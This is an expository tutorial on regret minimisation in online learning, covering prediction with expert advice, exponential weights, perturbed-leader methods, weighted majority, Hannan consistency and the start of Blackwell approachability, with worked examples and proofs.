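# Regret against a comparison class: minimax decision procedures for arbitrary sequences

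## Deciding in sequence without a model of the data

Many decisions are made repeatedly, each before its outcome is known. A commuter picks a route every morning, and a fund manager rebalances a portfolio every month. The usual statistical approach is to assume that the outcomes come from a stationary random process, estimate that process from past data, and pick the decision with the smallest expected loss under the estimate. This calculation is unjustified if the process changes or if the outcomes never came from a random process.

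Regret minimisation does not assume that a random process generates the outcomes. They may form any sequence, including one that an opponent picks to do damage. The decision maker aims for a total loss close to that of the best member of a set of alternatives named in advance. The survey *Regret in the On-Line Decision Problem* (Foster and Vohra, 1999) describes the difficulty as having to decide before having any knowledge, "even probabilistic", about the state of the world. The subject has several names (prediction with expert advice, prediction of individual sequences, online learning), largely because statisticians, game theorists, information theorists and computer scientists worked on it for decades with little contact.

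### The protocol

The *learner* is the decision maker. An *expert* is any rule that recommends a decision in every round, however poor its recommendations, so "always say rain" counts. There are N experts and T rounds, and round t runs as follows.

1. Each expert announces its recommendation.
2. The learner commits to a probability distribution p_t over the experts, where p_t(i) is the probability of following expert i.
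3. The environment sets the outcome, and with it a loss ℓ_t(i) between 0 and 1 for every expert i.
4. The learner draws one expert, I_t, from p_t, follows it and incurs the loss ℓ_t(I_t). The learner then sees the losses of all N experts, including the ones it did not follow.

Blum and Mansour use this set-up in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, apart from the announcements in step 1, but they define the learner's loss as the expected loss Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(i) instead of the loss of the draw. This difference matters later.

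*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) uses the example of several forecasters who each give a probability of rain every morning, and a learner who has to act on their advice. Suppose there are three forecasters, A, B and C. Rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, and a forecaster's loss is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. The learner has no idea whom to trust and picks one of the three with equal probability every day.

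| Day | Weather | A: forecast (loss) | B: forecast (loss) | C: forecast (loss) | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 0.8 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.9) | 0.53 |
| 2 | dry | 0.6 (0.6) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.43 |
| 3 | dry | 0.3 (0.3) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.30 |
| 4 | rain | 0.7 (0.3) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.4 (0.6) | 0.47 |
| Total | | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.73 |

Forecaster A has the smallest total, 1.4, so the learner's expected regret after four days is about 0.33. In general,

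regret = Σ_t ℓ_t(I_t) − min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i),

with both sums running over the same T outcomes. The minimum stands outside the sum, so the comparison is with one expert followed throughout. Someone who could name the best forecaster afresh each day would have lost only 0.8 over the four days, and against that standard the learner's regret would be 0.93. The set of alternatives that supply the yardstick is the *comparison class*, and a regret figure means nothing until somebody has named it.

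### Why the target is relative

No learner can guarantee a total loss below T, because the protocol allows the environment to give every expert a loss of 1 in every round.

Worst-case total loss is a poor way to compare rules even when some answer is always right, as in predicting a sequence of zeros and ones. Tossing a fair coin gives T/2 expected errors on every sequence of length T. No rule can guarantee fewer, because if the sequence came from fair coin tosses, any rule would average T/2 errors, so it makes at least T/2 expected errors on some sequence. Pure guessing is therefore optimal by this criterion, and a rule that would pick up an obvious pattern ranks no higher. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call this kind of analysis "fruitless" and turn to relative loss. On a sequence that looks random, the experts also do badly, as long as there are not too many of them, so the learner has little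 regret. The hard sequences are those with some structure that one expert exploits, because the learner has to find out quickly which expert it is.

The comparison class cannot be too large, however. Blum and Mansour show that if it contains every possible way of switching among N actions over T rounds, every learner has regret of at least T(1 − 1/N) on some sequence of losses. In each round t, this sequence assigns loss 0 to the action with the lowest probability under the learner's distribution p_t and loss 1 to all the others. The lowest probability is at most 1/N, so the learner's expected loss in each round is at least 1 − 1/N, while the switching rule that always picks the action with loss 0 has no loss. With three forecasters and 10,000 days, the regret is at least 6,666, two thirds of the largest possible loss. The standard comparison class is therefore smaller and consists of the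 N experts, each followed from beginning to end.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, interpret a comparison class of experts in two ways. The experts can be black boxes, perhaps with private information, and the learner aims only to do as well as the best of them. Or the class can be a statistical model, with each expert the ideal forecaster for one possible state of nature. Small regret is then a form of robustness, because the learner does almost as well as the member of the model that best fits the observed data, even if no state in the model fits the world.

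Small regret does not guarantee small loss. If all three weather forecasters are poor, a learner with zero regret does only as well as the best of them.

### Minimax regret as the value of a game

How small can the learner keep its regret when the sequence is as bad as possible? This has an exact formulation as a game between the learner and an *adversary* who sets the losses. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, write its value in essentially this form:

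V_T = min(p_1) max(ℓ_1) E(I_1) … min(p_T) max(ℓ_T) E(I_T) [ Σ_t ℓ_t(I_t) − min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i) ]

Here min(p_1) is the minimum over the learner's first distribution, max(ℓ_1) the maximum over the adversary's first set of losses, and E(I_1) the average over the learner's random draw. The order from left to right is the order of play, and it fixes what each side knows:

- When the learner picks p_t, it knows all earlier losses and its own earlier draws, and nothing about ℓ_t.
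- When the adversary picks ℓ_t, it knows everything the learner knew and also p_t. It does not know I_t, since that draw stands further to the right.
- The minimum over i comes after everything else, so the comparator has the benefit of complete hindsight.

Both players know the number of rounds, T, in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also let the adversary choose the experts' advice, which adds a maximum over the advice at the start of each round. Any guarantee in their version therefore holds even when the advice is chosen to mislead.

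In the one-round game, the adversary gives loss 0 to the expert to which the learner assigns the least probability and loss 1 to the rest. The learner therefore does best by spreading its probability evenly, and the value is 1 − 1/N, or two thirds for three experts. In longer games, the main question is whether V_T grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round vanishes. Rakhlin and colleagues call a class "online learnable" when this holds. An upper bound on V_T means that some strategy keeps regret within the bound on every sequence. A lower bound means that every strategy has regret at least that large on some sequence.

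The adversary is a device for reasoning about worst cases. A guarantee against the worst sequence also holds for sequences that nobody designed, such as weather data.

### Why the learner must randomise

In the game above the learner's only secret is its random draw. Take that away and the game is lost.

Suppose a learner must predict a sequence of T zeros and ones, with loss 1 for each error, and is compared with two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. If the learner is deterministic, its prediction is a fixed function of the past, so the adversary can compute it and choose the opposite outcome. The learner then errs in all T rounds. Exactly one expert errs in each round, so the better expert errs at most T/2 times. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/2, or 1/2 per round, however large T is.

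A natural rule for choosing between the experts "always 0" and "always 1" is to follow whichever has made fewer errors so far, with ties going to "always 0". On the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, this rule predicts 0, 1, 0, 1, … and is wrong every time.

With more actions, the learner can do worse relative to the best one. Suppose there are N actions, and in each of T rounds the action the learner is about to take has loss 1 and the others have loss 0. Blum and Mansour note that the learner must take some action in at most T/N rounds, so the best action loses at most T/N (rounded down) while the learner loses T. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the best action loses at most 3,333 and the learner loses 10,000.

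A learner that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two constant experts partly escapes the trap. Its expected loss in each round is 1/2 whatever the adversary does, so the adversary can cause large regret only by making one of the experts good, and a better learner can detect that pattern. Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, state more generally that in this kind of problem, any rule whose average payoff matches what the player could have earned knowing the long-run frequency of outcomes must sometimes randomise.

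In the rain example, the learner need not randomise if it may announce a probability and the loss is the distance from the outcome. Announcing 0.5 then gives the same loss as a coin toss between 0 and 1 gives on average. More generally, whenever decisions can be averaged and the loss function is convex (the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses), the learner can use a deterministic weighted average of the experts' advice instead of randomising. It still needs to randomise when choices cannot be averaged, such as which of two roads to drive.

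### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

An *oblivious* adversary fixes the whole sequence of outcomes before the first round. An *adaptive* adversary can choose the outcome in round t based on the learner's earlier draws I_1, …, I_{t−1}. The distinction matters only when the learner randomises, because an adversary that knows a deterministic learner's rule can compute all of its moves in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider the oblivious model realistic for predicting the weather or the bits of a speech signal, but not for the stock market or games against other players.

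Against many procedures, an adaptive adversary gains nothing by watching the learner's draws, in the sense that a regret bound for fixed sequences still holds. Suppose that p_t depends only on past outcomes and never on the learner's own past draws. Then any fixed sequence determines the distributions p_1, …, p_T, and therefore the sum of expected losses, Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(i). If this sum exceeds the best expert's loss by at most B on every fixed sequence, the same bound holds on whichever sequence an adaptive adversary produces, because that sequence is one of them.

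The result still compares the learner's loss with the best expert's loss on the outcomes that actually occurred. If the learner had followed that expert from the start, an adaptive opponent might have chosen different outcomes. A different measure, policy regret, accounts for such reactions.

### Expected and realised loss

A bound on expected loss limits the average over the learner's random draws, but the learner makes those draws only once. A learner who can divide a budget among the experts in the proportions p_t incurs that average, while one who has to pick a single expert I_t each round incurs Σ_t ℓ_t(I_t), which may be higher.

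The gap is easy to control. Let X_t be the realised loss in round t minus its expected value, that is, ℓ_t(I_t) − Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(i). Given everything that happened before the draw, X_t has mean zero, and since losses lie in [0,1] its possible values span an interval of length at most 1. The *Azuma–Hoeffding inequality* applies to sums of such terms. For any δ between 0 and 1,

Σ_t X_t ≤ √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

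With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is √(5,000 × 2.996), or about 122.4. The probability that sampling adds more than about 122 to the expected loss, or 0.012 per round, is therefore at most 5%. Reducing δ to 0.1% raises the bound only to about 186. The bound does not depend on N or on the difficulty of the sequence. The terms need not be independent and only have to have mean zero given the past, so the inequality also holds against an adaptive adversary. The probability comes entirely from the learner's own randomisation.

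This term grows like the square root of T, so it vanishes per round, and a learner with small expected regret will also have small realised regret over a long run. The limiting version is *Hannan consistency*, which requires that, with probability one, on every sequence, the realised regret divided by T has an upper limit of at most zero. (The limit may be negative, since a learner that changes experts at the right moments can beat all of them.) Rakhlin and colleagues distinguish this from their own criterion. Hannan consistency concerns one game that never ends, whereas V_T is defined for a separate game at each horizon T, with expected regret as the score. A procedure built for a known T therefore needs some adjustment before it can be Hannan consistent. Hannan consistency also doesn't require any particular rate, so a procedure can satisfy it and still learn very slowly.

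### What the absence of a distribution leaves in place

The outcomes need not be independent, stationary or even random. They may trend, cycle, correlate over time or change abruptly, and the learner needs no prior over these patterns. Several easily overlooked assumptions remain.

The regret guarantees assume that losses have a known bound. If losses lie between 0 and M instead of 0 and 1, every regret bound is multiplied by M. Without any limit on losses the guarantee fails, because in the last round the adversary can assign an enormous loss to whichever of two experts the procedure is more likely to follow and none to the other, which adds at least half of that loss to the regret. The assumption is a real restriction for financial returns or insurance claims.

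The comparison class is fixed before play begins. Its experts may be complex and may change their advice from round to round, but the guarantee does not cover a rule outside the class, even if in hindsight that rule would have performed very well.

After each round, the learner observes enough to work out what every expert would have lost, as an investor can from published prices. A commuter who took the bridge usually doesn't know how long the tunnel would have taken. This harder variant, where the learner sees only the loss from its own choice, is called the multi-armed bandit problem and needs modified procedures. The learner must also keep its draw I_t private until the outcome is set, because an opponent who sees it first can respond as if the learner were deterministic.

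### Origins

The problem grew out of Herbert Robbins's work around 1950 on pooling information across many similar statistical decisions. His student James Hannan had been a US Army weather forecaster in the Second World War. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he recalls forecasting by searching old records for days like the current one and predicting whatever had usually followed. Hannan's 1957 paper on repeated play gave the first procedure with the kind of vanishing regret now named after him. The procedure adds random noise to each action's past losses and then chooses the action with the smallest total.

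David Blackwell had meanwhile studied games whose payoffs are vectors in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), submitted in September 1954. He later saw that his theorem on steering the average payoff yields Hannan's result. In 1965 Thomas Cover found how fast minimax regret grows for the two constant experts, "always 0" and "always 1", down to the leading constant.

Few people read Hannan closely at the time. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi suspect that his cryptic style and notation were the reason. They describe at least two forecasting strategies from the early 1990s, one of them by Foster and Vohra, as unrecognized rediscoveries of Hannan's idea. By then computer scientists, among them Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Volodya Vovk, had independently arrived at the same problem and developed procedures that weight each expert by its past losses.

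## Weighting experts by their past losses

Hannan's random noise and the computer scientists' weights both repair a simpler rule, which is to follow the expert with the lowest total loss so far. Computer scientists call this rule *follow the leader* and game theorists call it *fictitious play*. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi recall Julia Robinson's famous proof that if both players of a two-person zero-sum game use it, the average payoff converges to the value of the game. Against an arbitrary sequence of losses, however, it can perform about as badly as any rule.

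### How following the leader fails

Suppose two experts have losses (1/2, 0) in round 1, (0, 1) in round 2, (1, 0) in round 3, (0, 1) in round 4, and keep alternating. After round 1 the totals are 1/2 and 0, so the learner follows the second expert and loses 1. The totals are then 1/2 and 1, so the learner switches to the first expert and loses 1 again. The leader changes after every round, and the new leader always loses 1 in the next round. Over 10,000 rounds the learner loses at least 9,999, while the experts lose 4,999.5 and 5,000. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, use this example with the two experts exchanged.

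The half point in round 1 rules out later ties, so the learner's losses after that round don't depend on how ties are broken. Without it, the experts would be level after every second round, as with the two constant experts earlier, and the regret might seem to come from the tie-breaking rule. Blum and Mansour show that when losses are 0 or 1, following the leader with a fixed tie-breaking rule loses at most N L\* + N − 1, where L\* is the best expert's total loss. Splitting the probability evenly among tied leaders lowers this bound to (1 + ln N) L\* + ln N. That is a large improvement, but the learner's loss can still be a multiple of the best expert's, so regret can still grow in proportion to T. For example, if the losses alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), a learner who splits ties loses 1/2 on average in the tied rounds and 1 in the others, which averages 3/4 per round, against 1/2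 for either expert.

Kalai and Vempala show that the regret of following the leader is at most the number of times the leader changes. When the leader stays the same, the learner's loss in that round equals the rise in the lowest total, so regret does not increase. When the leader changes, regret rises by at most 1. The rule therefore works well when one expert takes a lasting lead early, but it can do poorly when the experts' totals stay close. The learner can avoid this by reacting less sharply to a small lead.

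### Exponential weights

One way to do so is to give every expert a positive probability that falls smoothly as the expert's total loss rises. The procedure has one parameter, the *learning rate* η > 0.

1. Before the first round, give each expert i the weight w_1(i) = 1.
2. In round t, follow expert i with probability p_t(i) = w_t(i)/W_t, where W_t is the sum of all N weights.
3. After seeing the losses, set w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i) exp(−η ℓ_t(i)) and go back to step 2.

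An expert with total loss L therefore has weight exp(−ηL). Only differences in total loss affect the probabilities, so a round in which all experts lose the same amount leaves them unchanged. If one expert's total loss exceeds another's by D, its probability is exp(−ηD) times the other's. As η approaches zero, the probabilities become equal whatever the losses, and as η grows without limit, the procedure approaches following the leader.

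The table shows the first four rounds of the bad sequence with η = ln 2, or about 0.69. With this rate, a loss of 1 halves an expert's weight, and a loss of 1/2 multiplies it by about 0.71.

| Round | Weights | Probabilities | Losses | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1/2, 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.71, 1.00 | 0.41, 0.59 | 0, 1 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.71, 0.50 | 0.59, 0.41 | 1, 0 | 0.59 |
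| 4 | 0.35, 0.50 | 0.41, 0.59 | 0, 1 | 0.59 |
| Total | | | 1.5, 2 | 2.01 |

The learner still leans towards the wrong expert in every round after the first, but only slightly. Its regret after four rounds is 0.51. A learner who tosses a coin in round 1 and then follows the leader has an expected loss of 3.25 and a regret of 1.75.

### Proof of the regret bound

The proof tracks the logarithm of the total weight W_t. When the learner's expected loss in a round is high, much of the weight lies on experts with high losses, so the total weight falls sharply. But the total is never less than the weight of the best expert. Together, these facts limit how much the learner can lose. The version below, with the best constants, is from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi.

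The learner's expected loss in round t is m_t = Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(i), M is the sum of m_t over all T rounds, and L\* is the best expert's total loss. At the start, W_1 = N.

*The lower bound.* After T rounds the best expert has weight exp(−ηL\*), and the total is at least as large. Hence

ln(W_{T+1}/W_1) ≥ −ηL\* − ln N.

*The upper bound.* In a single round the total weight changes by the factor

W_{t+1}/W_t = Σ_i p_t(i) exp(−η ℓ_t(i)),

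which is the average of exp(−ηX) when X is the loss of an expert drawn from p_t. Hoeffding's lemma applies to averages of this kind. If X lies between a and b, then for every real number s

ln E[exp(sX)] ≤ s E[X] + s²(b − a)²/8.

The last term comes from a second-order Taylor expansion. Its remainder is s²/2 times the variance of X under a reweighted distribution, and a variable confined to an interval of length b − a has a variance of at most (b − a)²/4. With s = −η and losses in [0,1], the lemma gives

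ln(W_{t+1}/W_t) ≤ −η m_t + η²/8.

Adding up the T rounds gives ln(W_{T+1}/W_1) ≤ −ηM + η²T/8.

*Putting them together.* The lower bound cannot exceed the upper bound, so −ηL\* − ln N ≤ −ηM + η²T/8. Dividing by η and rearranging,

M − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The four rounds in the table are consistent with the theorem. The final weights are 0.354 and 0.25, so ln(W_5/W_1) = ln(0.604/2) = −1.20, which lies between the lower bound of −1.73 and the upper bound of −1.15. The actual regret was 0.51, below the theorem's bound of 1.35.

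### Choosing the learning rate

The first term of the bound falls as η rises and the second term grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives

η = √(8 ln N / T),

at which point the two terms are equal and the bound becomes

M − L\* ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With T = 10,000 rounds and N = 10 experts, η is about 0.043. Each term of the bound is about 53.7, so the regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. At this value of η, an expert's total loss must exceed another's by about 54 before its probability falls to one tenth of the other's.

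Both terms describe losses that actually occur. Suppose one of the ten experts never loses and the other nine lose 1 in every round. The learner starts with probability 0.9 on the bad experts and loses about (ln N)/η, or 54, before almost all of its probability is on the good one. A higher η would shorten this phase. The second term covers the loss from reacting to noise. On the alternating sequence that defeats follow the leader, the current leader has probability 1/(1 + exp(−η/2)), which for small η is close to 1/2 + η/8. The leader then loses, so the learner loses about η/8 more per round than an even split would, which is the amount the second term allows. For two experts and 10,000 rounds, the formula sets η at about 0.024. The regret on that sequence is then about 30, compared with nearly 5,000 for following the leader.

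The bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm, so going from ten experts to a million raises it from 107 to 263. Regret per round falls to a target r or lower once T ≥ (ln N)/(2r²), which for ten experts and r = 0.01 is about 11,500 rounds. Doubling or halving the best η raises the bound by only a quarter, but a tenfold error raises it about fivefold. The formula for η requires the horizon T. A rate that declines over time does not, but it makes the constant in the bound larger. When N and T are both large, no procedure can guarantee a leading constant smaller than 1/√2.

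The proof needs only that the losses lie in [0,1] and that the learner fixes p_t before ℓ_t is known. Outcomes need not be independent or stationary, or even have a distribution. The lower bound is computed directly from the losses that occurred. The expectation in the upper bound is over the learner's choice of expert, with probabilities the learner has computed. Hoeffding's lemma holds separately in each round, whatever the losses are.

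The bound is on expected loss. If the learner draws a single expert in every round, the bound on realised regret also includes the sampling term of about 122, so the realised regret in the example is at most about 230 with probability at least 95%.

### Weighted majority and the aggregating algorithm

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's opening example is a simple precursor to shrinking weights. Suppose N experts predict zeros and ones, and the learner knows that one expert is never wrong. The learner can then predict with the majority of the experts that have been right every time. Each time the learner errs, at least half of these experts are eliminated, so it makes at most log₂ N errors. If no expert is perfect, the rule eventually eliminates every expert.

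Littlestone and Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1991) replaces elimination with a weighted vote. The learner has a pool of prediction algorithms and believes that one of them will do well, but does not know which. An algorithm that errs stays in the pool with a smaller weight. In the randomised version, the learner instead follows one expert, drawn with probability proportional to its weight. Blum and Mansour present this version with a weight that shrinks by the factor 1 − η at each error. The fraction of the total weight lost in a round is then exactly η times the learner's expected loss, which makes the argument from total weight easy to follow. Their bound is 2√(T ln N), or about 303 in the example with ten experts. The procedure is the same as exponential weights with the rate −ln(1 − η), so the gap between 303 and the exponential weights bound of 107 comes from a looser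 inequality and a different tuning.

Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) constructs a more general strategy that includes an earlier version of the weighted majority algorithm and the Bayesian rule as special cases. The Bayesian case arises when the experts state probabilities and an expert's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With η = 1, the weight exp(−L) is then the product of those probabilities, which is the expert's likelihood, and the normalised weights are posterior probabilities under equal priors. According to Vovk's later *Competitive On-line Linear Regression*, this logarithmic case was studied first, by DeSantis and colleagues, who analysed Bayesian mixing without assuming a true model, and the weighted majority algorithm for binary prediction followed.

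A statistician can read exponential weights as Bayesian updating with a general loss in place of the log-likelihood and a learning rate that tempers the updates. The regret bound does not depend on this reading and holds even when none of the experts is close to a true description of the data.

### Hannan's random noise

Hannan's procedure adds random noise to each action's past loss and then follows the leader. Chen (1997), in *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game*, restates it for a game in which the opponent has m possible moves. The player counts how often the opponent has made each move, adds an independent random number to each count, and plays the best response to the altered counts. This adds noise to the past losses because each action's past loss is a weighted sum of the counts. The random numbers are uniform between zero and a limit that grows like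 √t, so the player need not know T. Hannan's best bound on the expected regret is √(6mT) times the most that a change of action can alter the loss in one round. For an opponent with two moves, losses in [0,1] and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 346.

Noise proportional to √t can hide a small lead, but it is small compared with a lead that grows steadily with t. If one expert is better by 0.1 per round, its lead after 10,000 rounds is 1,000, and noise on the scale of 100 rarely hides it.

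Kalai and Vempala's modern form applies directly to experts. In each round, the learner draws an independent bonus for each expert from the exponential distribution with mean 1/ε, subtracts it from that expert's total loss, and follows the expert with the lowest result. Their analysis uses the inequality about changes of leader.

For a fixed sequence of losses, the learner's expected total loss is the same whether it draws new bonuses in every round or draws them once and keeps them, because its choice in each round has the same distribution either way. We can therefore assume that the learner draws them once, and treat them as a head start before round 1. By the inequality, the learner's expected total loss, C, is at most the expected rise in the lowest adjusted total plus the expected number of changes of leader.

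The number of changes is small because the exponential distribution is memoryless. If expert i is leading, its bonus exceeds a threshold set by the losses and the other bonuses, and the excess again has an exponential distribution with mean 1/ε. If expert i now incurs loss c, it keeps the lead whenever the excess is greater than c, which happens with probability exp(−εc) ≥ 1 − εc. The chance of a change is therefore at most ε times the leader's loss. Summed over all rounds, the expected number of changes is at most εC.

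The head start has a cost too. The lowest adjusted total begins at minus the largest bonus, and the largest of N such bonuses is on average at most (1 + ln N)/ε. It ends no higher than L\* minus the best expert's own bonus, which averages 1/ε. The expected rise is therefore at most L\* + (ln N)/ε, and

C ≤ L\* + (ln N)/ε + εC.

Since C is at most T, the regret is at most (ln N)/ε + εT. Setting ε = √(ln N / T) gives a bound of 2√(T ln N). For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the average bonus is about 66 and the bound is about 303.

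The inequality for C has the same form as the bound for exponential weights. More noise makes the leader change less often but raises the chance of favouring a poor expert, just as a lower learning rate makes the learner steadier but slower to adapt.

### Choosing among paths in a network

With ten experts, updating ten weights and drawing ten random numbers take similar amounts of computation. The difference becomes significant when the actions are combinations of smaller parts. Suppose a driver crosses a city grid of 20 by 20 blocks from one corner to the opposite one, moving only east or north. There are about 138 billion routes but only 840 street segments. After each trip, the driver learns the travel time on every segment.

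A learner could treat each route as an expert. The regret bound would remain moderate because the logarithm of 138 billion is only about 26, but storing and updating 138 billion weights is impractical. Kalai and Vempala observe that following a perturbed leader does not require these weights. The learner keeps one running total for each segment, adds one random number to each total and runs an ordinary shortest-path algorithm on the result. The algorithm returns the perturbed leader among all 138 billion routes.

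The same method works whenever the loss is linear, meaning that a decision is a vector d, the outcome is a vector s, and the loss is their inner product d · s. For the driver, d has a 1 for every segment on the route and a 0 elsewhere, and s lists the travel times. The learner then needs only a procedure that finds the best single decision for any vector of totals. It can use an existing optimisation algorithm for this as a black box, once per round.

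The proof for this general case starts with an imaginary learner that, in each round, picks the decision with the smallest total loss up to and including that round. This learner has no regret, which can be shown by induction. Suppose that after T rounds it has lost no more than the best fixed decision for those rounds. Then it has also lost no more than any other fixed decision over those rounds, including the one that will be best after round T + 1. It plays that decision in round T + 1, so it still has no regret. A real learner does not know the current round's loss, but if the noise is much larger than one round's losses, the perturbed totals with and without that round have nearly the same distribution. For example, if the noise is drawn uniformly from a cube, the two distributions are uniform over cubes that almost completely overlap, and the real learner can lose more than the imaginary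 one only where the cubes do not overlap.

The resulting bound on regret is

2√(D R A T),

where D is the largest distance between two decisions (the sum of absolute differences of their components), R is the largest possible loss in a round and A is the largest possible sum of the components of s. In the grid, with travel times between 0 and 1, these are 80, 40 and 840. Over 10,000 trips the bound is about 328,000, when the largest possible total travel time is 400,000. It says little until the number of trips is much larger. Exponential weights over all the routes would guarantee a regret of about 14,300. Both figures are upper limits, and neither predicts what would happen on real traffic, but they show that computational ease can come with a much weaker guarantee.

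Exponential weighting can also be practical for large sets. Kalai and Vempala describe earlier work by Takimoto and Warmuth, who use calculations on the edges to sample a path from the exponential-weights distribution without listing the paths. Such methods exist for several problems, but each requires its own construction, whereas the perturbed leader requires only a solver.

That solver has to be exact or very nearly so. If it may return a decision whose loss is α times the minimum, the argument about the imaginary learner picks up a factor of α in every round, and the guarantee weakens to α^T. Kalai and Vempala can recover a guarantee in some cases where the approximation holds for each component of the decision separately. The method does not cover nonlinear losses, such as those in portfolio selection, because running totals no longer summarise the past.

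### Comparing the two procedures

The table gives the guaranteed regret over 10,000 rounds for ordinary experts. The last column uses uniform noise between 0 and √(TN), for which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a bound of 2√(TN).

| Experts | Exponential weights | Perturbed leader, exponential noise | Perturbed leader, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 303 | 632 |
| 1,000 | 186 | 526 | 6,325 |
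| 1,000,000 | 263 | 743 | 200,000 |

With a million experts the uniform-noise bound exceeds the 10,000 that the learner could lose, so it guarantees nothing. The distribution of the noise matters more than the choice between noise and weights. For one distribution the two procedures coincide, as Xiao (2015) shows. Let each expert draw E_i from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and let the learner follow the expert with the smallest L(i) + (ln E_i)/η, which is also the expert with the smallest exp(ηL(i)) E_i. Each of these products is exponential with rate exp(−ηL(i)), and among independent exponential variables each is the smallest with probability proportional to its rate. The learner therefore follows expert i with probability proportional to exp(−ηL(i)), exactly as under exponential weights, so the bound in the second column also holds for the perturbed leader with this noise.

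For an ordinary list of experts, exponential weights is a better default than a perturbed leader. It has the smallest regret bound in the table and gives the probabilities p_t explicitly, while a perturbed leader gives only one draw at a time. Where decisions can be averaged, Kalai and Vempala suggest averaging many draws, which takes one optimisation per draw.

Both procedures withstand an adaptive adversary as long as the perturbed leader uses new noise in every round. Its probabilities then depend only on past losses, not past draws, so a bound for fixed sequences also holds against such an adversary. Reusing the noise from the first round is harmless on a fixed sequence, as in the proof above, but an adaptive adversary can exploit it. With two experts, the adversary can raise the loss of whichever one the learner follows until the learner switches, which reveals the difference between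 the two bonuses. The learner is then predictable, and the adversary can repeat the alternating sequence around the switching point.

When the sequence doesn't react to the learner's decisions, the learner can reuse noise to avoid changing its decision too often, which may take a lot of work. Kalai and Vempala take the example of a binary search tree, a data structure in which frequently requested items should lie near the top. Recomputing the best tree before every lookup would be impractical. Their "lazy" version draws one random grid at the start, with a spacing equal to the width of the noise. In each round it uses the only grid point inside the cube of possible perturbed totals. That point has the same distribution as a total perturbed with new noise, but it changes only when the cube has moved past it. For 100 items and a million lookups, the expected number of rebuilds is at most 10,000,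 and the expected loss from the lookups is the same as if the learner had drawn new noise every time.

The noise can also come from randomly sampling the record. In *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* (2016), the player draws a random sample of past rounds and follows the leader on those rounds alone. This is enough for Hannan consistency, although following the leader on the complete record is not. Regret matching, another repair of fictitious play, sets the probabilities directly from the regrets, without noise or exponentials.

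## Blackwell approachability: bringing average payoffs into a target set

Regret matching comes from a theory of games in which payoffs are vectors. A learner with ten experts has ten regrets, one against each expert, and needs to keep them all small at once. In his 1956 paper, Blackwell studied the general problem of when a player can bring the average payoff vector into a chosen set, whatever the opponent does. His answer also covers requirements that no single loss can express.

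### A game with vector payoffs

In each round the learner commits to an action x, and the opponent then picks an action y. An action is usually a probability distribution over a finite list of moves. The learner receives a payoff r(x, y), which is a vector with d components. The payoff is linear in each player's mixture, so a learner who mixes two actions half and half gets the average of their payoff vectors. After T rounds the average payoff is

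A_T = (1/T) Σ_t r(x_t, y_t).

The learner wants A_T to lie in or near a target set S, which is closed and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). The set is *approachable* if the learner has a rule that makes the distance between A_T and S go to zero as T grows, for every sequence of the opponent's actions.

When the payoff is a single number and the target is "at least c", von Neumann's minimax theorem covers the single-round case. If the learner can reach c whenever it sees the opponent's mixed action first, then it also has one mixed action that reaches c against all of the opponent's mixed actions, so it can reach c even when it moves first.

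This fails for vectors, as a small example in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) shows. The learner and the opponent each pick a number between 0 and 1, x and y respectively, and the payoff is the point (x, y). The target is the diagonal, where x = y. A learner who sees y first can copy it, but one who moves first cannot guarantee reaching the target, because no single x equals every possible y.

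Over many rounds the learner can still bring the average onto the diagonal, although the opponent decides where on the diagonal it ends up. The learner tracks D, the sum of its own numbers minus the sum of the opponent's, and plays 0 when D is positive and 1 when D is negative. Suppose the learner starts with 0.5 and the opponent plays 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. D is −0.3 after the first round, so the learner plays 1 and D becomes 0.4. The learner then plays 0 and D becomes −0.2. Each move pushes D towards zero or past it by less than 1, so D always stays between −1 and 1, and the two averages differ by at most 1/T after T rounds.

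### Blackwell's theorem in two forms

Shimkin (2018), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, gives two conditions, each necessary and sufficient for a closed convex set S to be approachable. For a direction u, let h(u) be the largest value of the inner product u · s over all s in S.

- *Halfspace condition.* For every direction u, the learner has an action x such that u · r(x, y) ≤ h(u) for every y. In other words, the learner can force the payoff of a single round into any halfspace that contains S.
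- *Response condition.* For every mixed action y of the opponent, the learner has an action x such that r(x, y) lies in S.

The response condition is usually easier to check, but the halfspace condition leads to an algorithm. In the diagonal game, the response condition holds because the learner can copy y. The halfspace condition also holds because playing 0 keeps the payoff in the halfspace x ≤ y and playing 1 keeps it in the halfspace x ≥ y, though the learner can't enforce both inequalities in the same round.

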